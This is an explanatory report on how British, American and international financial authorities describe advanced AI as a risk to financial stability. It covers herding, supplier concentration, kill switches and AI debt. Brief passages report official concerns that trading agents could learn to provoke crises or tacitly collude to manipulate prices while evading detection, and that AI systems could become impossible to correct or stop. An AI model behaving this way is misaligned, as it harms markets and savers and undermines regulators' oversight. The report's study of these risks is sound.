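# How Legislators, Finance Ministers and Central Bankers Describe the Risks of Advanced AI

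## Who speaks for legislatures and financial authorities, and what do they mean by systemic risk?

Legislators, finance ministers and central bankers now regularly describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger to the financial system and to national security. The risks they name include AI-assisted cyberattacks on banks, a crash in the shares of AI companies, trading programs that all sell at once, and many banks' dependence on a few technology suppliers. Legislators also name risks such as fraud, job losses, and AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Some critics think officials overstate speculative dangers, while others think they describe serious ones too mildly.

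The effect of a warning about AI depends partly on the role in which the speaker gives it. In a typical warning, Andrew Bailey wrote in August 2026 to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system and reports to the G20. Bailey named cyber risk as the most immediate concern about the newest AI models and asked governments to support their safe release (FSB, 2026). He had no power to give orders as FSB chair, but as Governor of the Bank of England he also chairs a committee that can give regulators binding instructions.

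### Who can do what

Legislatures have the strongest powers but use them slowly. A parliament can pass laws that bind banks, AI companies and the central bank. Its committees can summon ministers, officials and executives, question them in public and publish findings, though the government can reject those findings. In Britain, the most relevant committee is the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulators.

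Finance ministries draft financial legislation and often set the terms on which central banks work. In the UK, Parliament set out these terms in the *Financial Services Act 2012*, which created the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) to identify and act on risks to the whole financial system. At least once a year, the Treasury must send the FPC recommendations about its job. The FPC must reply to each in writing, saying what it has done, what it will do, or why it will not act. The Treasury also designates "critical third parties", which are suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability because of the services they provide to financial firms. Regulators may oversee these suppliers once they are designated.

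Central banks set interest rates, and many also make rules for banks. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, required large banks to hold more capital to absorb losses. It also put them through stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a severe but plausible scenario.

The FPC works through other regulators. Before it can issue a binding direction, the Treasury must make an order naming the type of measure, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it. In an emergency the Treasury can make the order before Parliament votes, but it lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. The FPC can then direct the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, or the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices markets, to apply the measure to a class of firms, but not to one named firm. It can also make recommendations that those two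 regulators must either follow or publicly explain rejecting, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page. The Act also lets the FPC make recommendations to anybody else, presumably including an AI company, but those recipients have no duty to respond. The FPC can therefore make banks hold more capital in case of an AI-related shock, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

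American law is broader in one respect. Congress told the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators under the Treasury Secretary, to look for threats from large financial companies and also for risks that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace". The council's *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response* (2023) reproduces that wording. The council can also bring officials and private companies together, as it did in a series of roundtables on AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, gave the speech *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2026) at one of them.

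International bodies work mostly by persuasion. The G7, a smaller club of rich democracies, and the G20 have no power to legislate, so they give tasks to others. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors founded the FSB's predecessor in 1999, and G20 leaders endorsed the present body's revised charter in 2012, according to the FSB (2020). The FSB's members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its decisions do not bind them, and it says it operates by "moral suasion and peer pressure". Members promise to adopt international standards and to let their peers review whether they have. In October 2025 the FSB (2025) announced that it would shift its focus from developing policy to checking that countries had carried out existing agreements, but within a year its chair was warning of a new kind of risk.

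The International Monetary Fund (IMF) can attach conditions when it lends to a government in trouble, but on AI it can offer only analysis and advice. It runs early-warning exercises with the FSB. FSB reviewers also use the IMF's and World Bank's assessments of national financial systems, so a government can hear an IMF criticism again from its peers.

### A shock and the links that spread it

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until the system can no longer serve the economy. In *Systemic Risk* (2000), a survey for the European Central Bank, the economists Olivier De Bandt and Philipp Hartmann divided the idea into a shock and the mechanism that carries it from one institution or market to the next. They regarded the mechanism as the core of the concept.

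Suppose a regional bank fails because of fraud by its own staff. This shock becomes systemic only if the damage spreads beyond that bank. Other banks had lent to it, and one of them needed the repayment to meet its own bills that afternoon. Depositors elsewhere cannot see which banks have lost money, so out of fear they start withdrawing from sound ones as well. Banks keep only a fraction of deposits in cash and lend out the rest for years, so even a sound bank facing a rush must sell assets at low prices and stop lending. A manufacturer with no connection to the fraud then cannot borrow to pay for parts.

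A deep recession or a stock market crash can hit many institutions at once without one failure causing the next, and De Bandt and Hartmann counted such cases as systemic in a broad sense. The distinction matters for AI because an attack that cripples one bank threatens others through contagion, while a flaw in software that hundreds of banks use is closer to a common shock. The remedies also differ, since emergency lending to a single bank may stop contagion early but does little when every bank is in trouble for the same reason.

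Officials do not all define systemic risk the same way. Staff of the IMF, the FSB and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) for the G20. Its definition requires a disruption to financial services that could seriously harm the real economy. A fall in asset prices counts only if it also disrupts a financial service, for instance by weakening banks until they lend less. AI shares could therefore collapse, at enormous cost to their owners, without causing a systemic event. The British Act's definition covers any risk to the stability of the UK financial system or a significant part of it, wherever the risk comes from, and does not mention damage to the wider economy.

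The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) uses a similar split between shocks, which are hard to predict, and vulnerabilities, which its staff can watch as they build up. Here a vulnerability is a weakness that would make a shock worse, whereas in computing, and in most discussion of AI and cyberattacks, it is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. The Federal Reserve tracks four kinds of financial vulnerability: high asset prices, heavy borrowing by households and businesses, leverage in the financial sector (investing with borrowed money, which magnifies gains and losses), and funding that investors can withdraw quickly. This is why central bankers often spend less time on whether an AI-related shock will happen than on how much it would damage the financial system. Federal Reserve staff concede that some risks are too new or too hard to quantify for the framework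 to capture. This may be true of several of the AI risks.

Evidence about systemic risk is also limited, partly because severe events are rare. De Bandt and Hartmann found that many tests for contagion between banks had not ruled out the simpler explanation that a bad economy had caused the banks to fail together. They quoted two other economists who compared systemic risk to the Loch Ness monster, because everyone could describe it but nobody had proved an encounter. The 2008 crisis provided a clear example of a systemic event, but it did not make the next one any easier to predict.

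### Frontier AI and agentic AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by late 2026. The term excludes much of the AI that banks have used for years, such as programs that score loan applications or flag suspicious card payments, because each of those does one job. A general-purpose model that is good at writing software may also be good at breaking it. That worry became concrete on 7 April 2026, when the company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but withheld it from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

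Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A chatbot can suggest where a company should keep its spare cash, while an agent with the right permissions can also check the balance, pick a fund and place the order.

"Frontier" describes how capable a model is, and "agentic" describes how much it does unsupervised. A modest model with authority to move money is therefore agentic, while a frontier model that only drafts memos is not. Officials often conflate the two, as in the FSB (2026) summary of Bailey's letter, which describes frontier models as having growing "autonomy and problem-solving abilities".

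### What a mandate lets an official say

Central bankers have to connect what they say about AI to their legal mandate. Philip Jefferson, Vice Chair of the Federal Reserve, did this openly in his speech *AI, the economy, and financial stability* (2025). He first discussed AI in relation to the two goals Congress has set, maximum employment and price stability, and then turned to financial stability, because those goals depend on it. The FPC's main duty concerns the resilience of the financial system, and supporting the government's policy on growth and employment is secondary. An FPC member who thinks chatbots are harming children has no obvious way to raise the issue there, whereas an MP can raise it along with any other harm constituents write in about.

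So a central bank's silence about a danger of AI is weak evidence that its officials think the danger is small. Its warnings also need careful reading. The 2012 Act requires the FPC to consider how it can contribute to stability by disclosing its views on "possible systemic risks". Publishing warnings is therefore part of the committee's work, and a warning may concern a risk that its members think is possible but unlikely.

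### How official statements differ

Financial stability reports are usually the most cautious documents and contain the most data. They present an institution's view, and a careless sentence could unsettle markets. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* cites unnamed "industry experts" as suggesting that AI could open up new possibilities for cyberattacks. The FPC also publishes a record within six weeks of each meeting. It summarises the discussion without identifying who said what, so a reader cannot tell whether one member was much more worried than the rest.

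The Federal Reserve's reports include a survey that records the views of market contacts, not the Federal Reserve's own opinion. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) reported in November that 87% of respondents had named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring and 30% in autumn 2025. In another edition of the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, the question is which shocks would do the most damage "if realized", so the answers do not measure how likely respondents think those shocks are. One autumn round had 23 respondents, so one person changing their mind would move the result by about four percentage points. The rise is still large, even for such a small group.

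Officials can speak more freely in speeches than in institutional reports. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, told a panel in Singapore that he worried the United States would lower its guardrails too far as finance adopts AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025). A report that the whole Board had to approve would probably not have included that remark. In 2026, Barr opened a speech on some potential financial stability implications of AI by noting that it was his fourth in twelve months devoted entirely to the subject.

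Some letters are almost routine, such as the FPC's reply to the Chancellor about its remit, in which the Bank of England (2025) outlined the committee's work on systemic risks in an annex. Bailey's letter to the G20 was more urgent, but the FSB's summary of it still contains a double hedge, that frontier AI "may have the ability materially to alter" cyber risk. Communiqués, the joint statements that close G7 and G20 meetings, tend to be even vaguer because every government has to accept the wording.

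Hearings tend to produce blunter statements, because witnesses can prepare but do not choose the questions, and a legislator can repeat a question. The committee reports that follow are often the bluntest official statements, because committees want a government to act and can criticise regulators by name, as the Treasury Committee did over AI in finance.

### Framing

Framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, or noticeable, so that a particular problem, cause, judgement and remedy stand out. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave this definition in his article *Framing* (1993). Willamette University's teaching page *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the definition and the functions that go with it.

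A hypothetical speaker might say, "Reckless technology companies have sold our banks AI that nobody understands, savers could lose their money, and Parliament must make these firms pass safety tests." In this account, the problem is the danger to savers, the cause is the companies' decision to sell systems that nobody understands, and the remedy is a law on testing. The word "reckless" expresses a moral judgement. Another speaker could change any of these parts, for example by blaming the banks for buying what they could not check and asking supervisors for stricter inspections. Neither speaker mentions the fraud that the same AI might catch.

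That kind of sentence is typical of politicians. The FSB's summary of Bailey's August letter includes a problem (cyber risk that could undermine confidence across the system), a cause (what frontier models can now do) and remedies (careful release, and firms that can recover from an attack). It contains almost no moral judgement. The word "responsible" hints at one, but the summary doesn't describe anyone behaving badly.

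## How could banks' and traders' own use of AI destabilise markets?

Before cyberattacks began to dominate official statements in 2026, central bankers worried mostly about financial firms' own use of AI. They argued that even if each bank or fund used it sensibly, the system could become more fragile, because many firms could make the same mistake, sell the same assets or lose the same supplier on the same day. The FPC gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025).

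### The official lists of risks

The FPC named four areas. The first is the core decisions of banks and insurers, such as who gets a loan and at what price. If many lenders build their models on the same open-source component or dataset, a hidden error in it will make all of them misjudge the same borrowers. Several large banks would then take losses together and cut lending. The FPC compared this to the years before 2008, when lenders and investors collectively mispriced the risk in repackaged debt. Such errors would take years to build up. In April 2025, British banks were only beginning to use AI to manage credit risk, though insurers already used it widely to set prices.

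Tobias Adrian, who heads the IMF's monetary and capital markets department, also warned in International Banker's *AI Is Transforming Finance. Can We Keep the Financial System Safe?* (2026) that lenders with similar models and data could expand and cut credit at the same time.

The second area is financial markets, where AI could lead firms to hold similar positions and then sell them at the same time. The third is firms' reliance on a few outside AI suppliers, and the fourth is cyber threats.

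The FSB had identified many of the same risks in its November 2024 report, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*: dependence on suppliers, correlated markets, cyber risk, and weaknesses in models, data and their governance. The last of these differs slightly from the FPC's first risk because it concerns how well a firm controls its models, whatever it uses them for. The FSB's October 2025 report examined how authorities could measure these risks. Its members were still working out which data to collect, and Bailey wrote in his letter presenting the report to the G20 that frameworks for monitoring AI "remain at an early stage" (FSB, 2025).

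### How herding works

Herding means many market participants buying or selling the same things at the same time. In the FPC's account, it starts with funds using similar models. They might use the same few commercial models, train their own on the same data, or converge on similar designs. When bad news arrives, the models respond to it in the same way and the funds sell. Prices fall, which prompts other models to sell too.

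Leverage makes this worse. A hypothetical fund has £100m of its own money and £400m of borrowed money, and its lenders let it hold assets worth up to five times its own money. If its £500m of bonds lose 5% of their value, or £25m, the fund has £75m of its own left and can hold only £375m of bonds. It still has £475m, so it must sell £100m, four times its loss. If 50 funds are in the same position, they must sell £5bn in total while prices are already falling, which pushes prices down further for everyone else. Economists call this a fire sale. Government bond prices influence other borrowing costs, so a fire sale of those bonds can make borrowing more expensive for companies and households that have never dealt with any of these funds.

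How much similarity matters is a question of arithmetic. As an illustration, suppose 50 funds trade the same bond. Each fund's daily trade averages zero, with a standard deviation of £100m, which means that on roughly two days in three it buys or sells less than £100m. The standard deviation of their combined trades is:

s × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of funds, s is the standard deviation of each fund's trades, and ρ is the correlation between any two funds' trades, from 0 if they trade independently to 1 if they trade identically. With a correlation of 0.5, the sum under the root is 50 + 50 × 49 × 0.5 = 1,275. Its square root is about 35.7, which gives £3.6bn. The last column repeats the calculation with ten times as many funds, each a tenth of the size.

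| Correlation between funds | 50 funds, £100m each | 500 funds, £10m each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0.7bn | £0.2bn |
| 0.1 | £1.7bn | £1.6bn |
| 0.5 | £3.6bn | £3.5bn |
| 1 | £5.0bn | £5.0bn |

When funds trade independently, their trades mostly cancel out because some buy while others sell. With 50 funds, even a correlation of 0.1 between their trades more than doubles the swings in their combined trading. Splitting the market among more firms hardly reduces these swings unless the firms think independently, so a market with hundreds of competitors can still be fragile.

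The formula takes the correlation as given, though, and the disagreement is about how AI will affect it. It also leaves out buyers such as pension funds, which may step in once prices are low enough. And correlation can jump in a crisis, so a regulator who measures it in a quiet month may underestimate the risk.

AI could make funds less alike. The FPC noted that better risk management might leave fewer leveraged funds caught out by a price move, and cited an FSB argument that investment managers could use AI to tailor portfolios to each client. High-frequency traders and hedge funds also told the FPC that they mostly build their models in-house and had found no single technique that beat the others across a range of tasks. This is fairly reassuring, though in-house models may still learn from the same price histories. The herding argument looks stronger for agents built on large language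 models, because only a few companies make the best models.

### Agents that exploit a crisis, or each other

The FPC also said that an autonomous trading model might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and start acting in ways that make one more likely. This could happen without anyone at the firm intending it or even noticing.

Models might also learn to collude. Suppose two programs repeatedly trade the same share, and each learns that when it competes hard for a trade, the other does the same and both earn less. Both may then compete less aggressively and trade at prices that benefit them at everyone else's expense. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site summarising a Financial Times report, described a Wharton business school simulation with this kind of result. The programs never communicated, so an investigator would find no messages between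 them, but by repeatedly responding to one another they could gradually come to manipulate prices. Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, warned that central banks and regulators may find such behaviour hard to detect, because strategies could change quickly and interactions are difficult to follow in real time.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity here means the ability to sell quickly without moving the price much, which depends on willing buyers.

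That month the FPC extended the concern from trading to ordinary savings. Widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). For example, a million customers might have agents that check the news every few minutes and move money away from any bank that looks doubtful. Together, these agents could empty a sound bank before its managers could contact the regulator, even if each agent did exactly what its owner asked.

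### A few suppliers behind many firms

Unlike herding, supplier concentration can hurt many firms even if their decisions have nothing in common. A bank's fraud checker may run on one company's AI model, which runs in another company's data centres, so two banks that chose different AI suppliers may still depend on the same cloud provider. Switching suppliers in an emergency is difficult because each bank has designed its tests, permissions and data storage around one supplier. The FPC gave the example of a widespread outage of one or several key models, which could leave many firms unable to make time-critical payments.

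The clearest recent case, which did not involve AI, was a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud computing company, on 20 October 2025. It disrupted apps and websites around the world, including those of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. Amazon later explained that two copies of an automated program had been updating the internet address of one of its databases in Virginia. One copy was running late and installed an old version of the address record. The other copy deleted that record while clearing out old versions, which left the database with no address, so software that relied on it could not find it. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the knock-on failures lasted most of the day.

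No British bank had made a mistake, and none could have fixed the problem. The outage is therefore good evidence that a single supplier can interrupt many firms at once, but weaker evidence that such an interruption would become systemic, since the services came back and no financial crisis followed. The same is true of the FPC's own example, the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that interrupted banking and payment services in July 2024.

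A faulty model update from a supplier might do more damage than an outage. An outage is obvious within minutes, but if the new version of a model slightly underestimates risk, every bank that uses it could misprice loans or positions in the same way for months before anyone noticed, which is a form of herding. The risk from suppliers is also why MPs pressed the Treasury to designate AI and cloud companies as critical third parties.

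### How much AI firms use, and what they let it do

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed British financial firms about their use of AI since 2019. In the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and another 10% planned to within three years. Firms said 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Around half the firms had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used.

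The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. Adoption had reached 86%, but autonomous trading was still limited, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. The survey also asked about agents. Business Quarter gave these shares of the firms that completed the full survey:

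| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The 2% here is a share of firms, while the 2% in 2024 was a share of uses, so the matching figures don't mean that nothing changed. Fewer than one firm in ten expected to let agents carry out trades in the following year, 凤凰网 reported, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not allow AI to decide trades by itself. That restriction presumably applies to newer AI, since computers have placed orders automatically for decades. Adrian pointed out that models already drive a large share of trading in the most liquid markets, and that much of this trading uses machine learning.

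The figures on suppliers are more worrying than those on autonomy. In 2024, outside companies provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that by 2026 they provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security.

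Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted that the survey was voluntary. Firms interested in AI may therefore have been more likely to answer. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so the 2% with broadly autonomous agents is about two firms. The percentages also give a small insurer the same weight as a bank that handles a large share of the country's bond trading, though the bank matters far more for financial stability.

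### Experiments with artificial traders

Few AI agents trade with real money, so researchers study them in experimental markets. *LLM Trading*, by Henning, Ojha and colleagues, uses an experiment that reliably produces bubbles and crashes among human volunteers. The traders buy and sell an asset whose true value they know, so a price far above that value is a bubble. In some markets all the traders were copies of one language model, and in others different models traded against each other. The models mostly kept prices near the true value, and their bubbles were much weaker than those people produce. Their strategies also varied less than people's do.

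del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, studied feedback. Each model's decision moved the market price, and the other models saw the new price before making their next decision. The models reproduced the broad patterns of human experiments, but again they differed less from one another than people do.

Those two results have opposite implications for market stability. Calmer traders should produce fewer bubbles, but traders who resemble one another have a higher ρ in the formula above, and if they are all wrong there may be nobody to take the other side of their trades. In these experiments the models knew the asset's value or could learn from a simple price history. In a real crisis, by contrast, nobody knows what an asset is worth, and the FPC doubted that AI models would cope well with unprecedented shocks.

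In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) found that language models kept to their assigned strategies in a simulated stock market with a realistic order book. This gives some grounds for optimism. If that holds more widely, firms that give their agents different instructions can keep some variety in the market even when the underlying model is the same, but firms that copy each other's instructions would lose that variety. The experiments used models far less capable than today's and involved no real money, so they are better evidence of what could happen than of how likely it is.

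The Bank of England is running its own version with the BIS and Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June 2026, uses language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare these agents with simpler ones that follow fixed rules, find out what makes their behaviour correlated, see whether they amplify stress, and then try interventions. The comparison with rule-following agents is the most useful part of the design, because herding is much older than AI and the policy question is how much AI adds to it.

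### Was the Bank right that the risk had not arrived?

On 1 April 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, wrote to the Treasury Committee that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk" (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She said the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly, because firms planned to use more of the technology. She also told MPs that the Financial Policy Committee had asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

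MPs published the letter on 16 April, according to Bruce's (2026) Reuters report, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. Breeden's finding that AI posed no systemic risk yet concerned how financial firms use AI. It might have looked badly out of date by then, because Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos and there was alarm about what attackers could do with it, but the finding could be right even if that cyber danger was serious.

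Later evidence has mostly supported the Bank's April finding on trading. The autumn survey found very few broadly autonomous agents, and in November the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited. In April, however, the Bank was relying on the 2024 edition of the survey, meetings with firms and market intelligence, so its finding was partly an informed judgement.

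It is less reassuring about suppliers, because a bank can keep people in charge of every trade and still depend on a model or data centre that most of its rivals also use. It also covers only advanced AI, not the older machine learning that already drives much of the trading in liquid markets.

The bigger weakness is that the finding could soon be out of date. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) cited estimates that the length of software task the newest models can complete was doubling about every four months in 2024. At that pace, it would double six times in the two years between surveys, a 64-fold increase. Banks adopt technology much more slowly than AI companies improve it, and a model that can do longer tasks won't necessarily be allowed to trade. Still, a survey every two years is a poor way to detect a risk that the Bank itself thinks might rise rapidly. MPs also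 wanted AI-specific stress tests, and the Bank replied that it was adding AI scenarios to its existing exercises.

### Switching off the machines

In the same speech, at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden asked what could be done if trading agents did start to herd. One option was to build public policy goals into the agents' own objectives, so that an agent would, for example, weigh the harm of selling into a collapsing market. But a fund whose agent holds back while its rivals sell will lose money, so few funds would adopt such agents unless a rule required them all to.

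She also suggested exploring a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown", but she did not propose a design.

Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers. In the United States, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The pause gives people time to check whether the news justifies the fall. It could be especially useful when AI agents herd, because it stops each sale from triggering the next and gives engineers time to look for a fault.

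Adrian, speaking on the same panel, doubted that such tools would work everywhere. An exchange can halt trading because all the orders pass through it. Many bonds trade privately between dealers and investors, with no central place to stop the trades. He raised the possibility that fast automated trading might spread into these markets. A switch aimed only at AI would also have to identify AI orders, which is hard when a person approves a trade that a model suggested.

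A circuit breaker can cause the selling it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days. Regulators then suspended it, acknowledging that some investors had hurried to sell before the next halt. AI agents would presumably learn where the threshold was and sell ahead of it faster than those investors did.

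Another objection is that the switch could disrupt payments. A fund may be counting on selling bonds this afternoon to pay what it owes this evening. If the market is closed, it can't pay, and whoever was expecting the money may be unable to pay someone else. A short halt probably causes few problems of this kind, but one lasting days could turn a fall in prices into widespread missed payments.

The objection is stronger if the switch turns off AI models themselves. The model behind a bank's trading agent may also be screening its payments for fraud, and disabling it would have much the same effect as the outage the FPC warned about in 2025. A narrower switch could leave the model running and withdraw only the agents' permission to place orders. Each firm would still need people or simpler programs ready to take over its positions within minutes. The longer it had relied on agents, the fewer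 staff it would have with recent experience of the job.

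## Could the AI investment boom end in a financial crisis?

A bank that never uses AI can still lose money on it, by lending to AI companies or to funds that hold their shares. Central bankers worry that investors have paid too much for those shares and lent too much for building data centres. If so, losses from a sharp fall in prices could spread through debt to parts of the financial system that have little to do with technology.

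This could happen even if the models work very well. They could still earn less than investors expect if customers adopt them slowly or rivals sell similar ones cheaply. On 1 October 2026, Bailey told the BBC that everybody was "currently priced to be a winner". He gave Netscape, an early internet leader that no longer exists, as a counterexample (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*).

### How the warnings changed

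In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that share valuations appeared stretched on several measures (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025*, 2025). It also drew attention to two American companies in the car industry that had just defaulted. Their borrowing combined high leverage, weak checks by lenders and structures that outsiders could not easily follow (Insurance Journal, 2025). Neither was an AI company, but the committee later raised similar concerns about AI debt.

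By December 2025, the Bank of England's warning also covered borrowing. Its *Financial Stability Report* that month cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5tn over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that, after war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and interest rates, the committee worried that expensive shares and private credit could come under strain at the same time. In July the committee also raised concerns about a large increase in borrowing to buy shares. The Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

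Other institutions reached similar views. In October 2026 the IMF named an AI-driven market correction as one of the main risks it saw, alongside rising government bond yields and cyberattacks (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). In November the European Central Bank (ECB) warned that "a shift in the AI narrative" could make prices fall abruptly (Xinhua, 2026, *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics*). The Federal Reserve published its own concerns the same month. All these institutions study the same few companies and much of the same market data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

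### High prices in a few companies

American share valuations in mid-2026 were approaching levels last seen in the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. The Bank's measure compares share prices with companies' average earnings over ten years and with the return on safe government bonds. AI only partly explains the high valuations, since even without the 30 main AI shares, the market was about as expensive by this measure as at any time since 2007.

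A ten-year average is a poor guide to companies whose profits are growing quickly, so the Bank also looked at forecast earnings, and shares looked expensive on that measure too. Those forecasts depend on companies getting enough chips and electricity, customers paying for AI on a large scale, and lenders continuing to finance construction. The ECB also cited competition from cheaper models as a risk, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

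If investors have overvalued AI companies, the losses would be larger because these companies account for so much of the stock market. In mid-2026 they made up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 made up about half the value of the world's listed shares. If AI shares fell by 40% and the other shares in the index kept their price, the index would fall by 20%. Savers in index funds and pension schemes would share that loss, including many who never chose to invest in AI.

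### Borrowing to build data centres

The largest borrowers are the "hyperscalers", the technology companies that run enormous data centres, which the Bank lists as Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Until 2025 AI-focused companies could mostly pay for construction from their own cash flow, but their planned spending then exceeded it. Between December 2025 and July 2026, analysts raised their forecast of the hyperscalers' investment in 2028 from less than $600bn to more than $1tn.

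Officials cite very different totals for AI debt because they count different things. The Bank's figure of about $450bn covers AI-related debt issued worldwide in 2026 up to early September. Dina reported that this was more than double the total for 2025. The Bank's later estimate of over $305bn covers only the hyperscalers' bonds, for the whole of 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Federal Reserve counts debt for "advanced computing". The American figures below come from two Chinese news summaries of its November report, 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026) and 凤凰网's *美联储重磅报告* (2026).

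| Institution | What it counted | Date or period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | AI-related debt issued worldwide | 2026, to early September | about $450bn |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' bond issues | all of 2026, estimated | over $305bn |
| Federal Reserve | Advanced-computing debt issued | by October 2026 | over $680bn |
| Federal Reserve | Advanced-computing public debt outstanding | October 2026 | over $1.1tn |
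| Federal Reserve | Future leases and guarantees for data centres | November 2026 report | about $3tn |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments | November 2026 report | over $4tn |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some debts twice. The last two are much larger than the others because they include promises that do not appear as debt in company accounts. Suppose a technology company wants a $10bn data centre. It can agree to rent the building for 15 years from a newly created company, which borrows the $10bn from investors. The new company owes the debt, but the investors lent because of the promised rent, so the technology company still carries much of the risk. The Federal Reserve concluded that technology companies with these arrangements could be far more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

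If demand for AI keeps growing, though, the company will need the data centres it has promised to rent and can pay for them out of revenue. The commitments become a problem only if it has to keep paying for data centres it can't fill.

The length of the loans adds another risk, because much of the debt issued so far runs for more than ten years, while the useful life of an AI chip is short and uncertain. For example, if a company repays a ten-year loan in equal yearly instalments and its chips are worthless after five years, it still owes half the money. The Bank noted that most of this debt had paid for buildings and facilities, which last longer than chips but can also become outdated. It also found mixed evidence on how fast chips lose value, since shortages had kept up demand for older ones.

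Companies in the AI business also finance one another. In a simple case, a chip maker invests $10bn in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10bn of sales, and its shares may rise, though no outside customer has yet paid for anything. Vamvakidis and Wu described an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300bn of equity investment and $650bn of debt, in exchange for $1.4tn of promised revenue.

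If the AI developer gets into trouble, the chip maker loses expected sales and the value of its investment, and the debt in the deal becomes less secure. Jason Wu of the IMF called this a "triple whammy", according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). The arrangement can make commercial sense if the developer finds enough paying customers. Until then, it makes real demand for AI hard to measure, as ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026).

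### Private credit and the software companies AI might replace

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make directly to companies, without a bank or a public bond market. The loans are rarely traded, so they have no daily market price, and a fund can be slow to recognise that a borrower is in trouble. The Bank cited an OECD estimate that the share of private credit financing AI investment had risen from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

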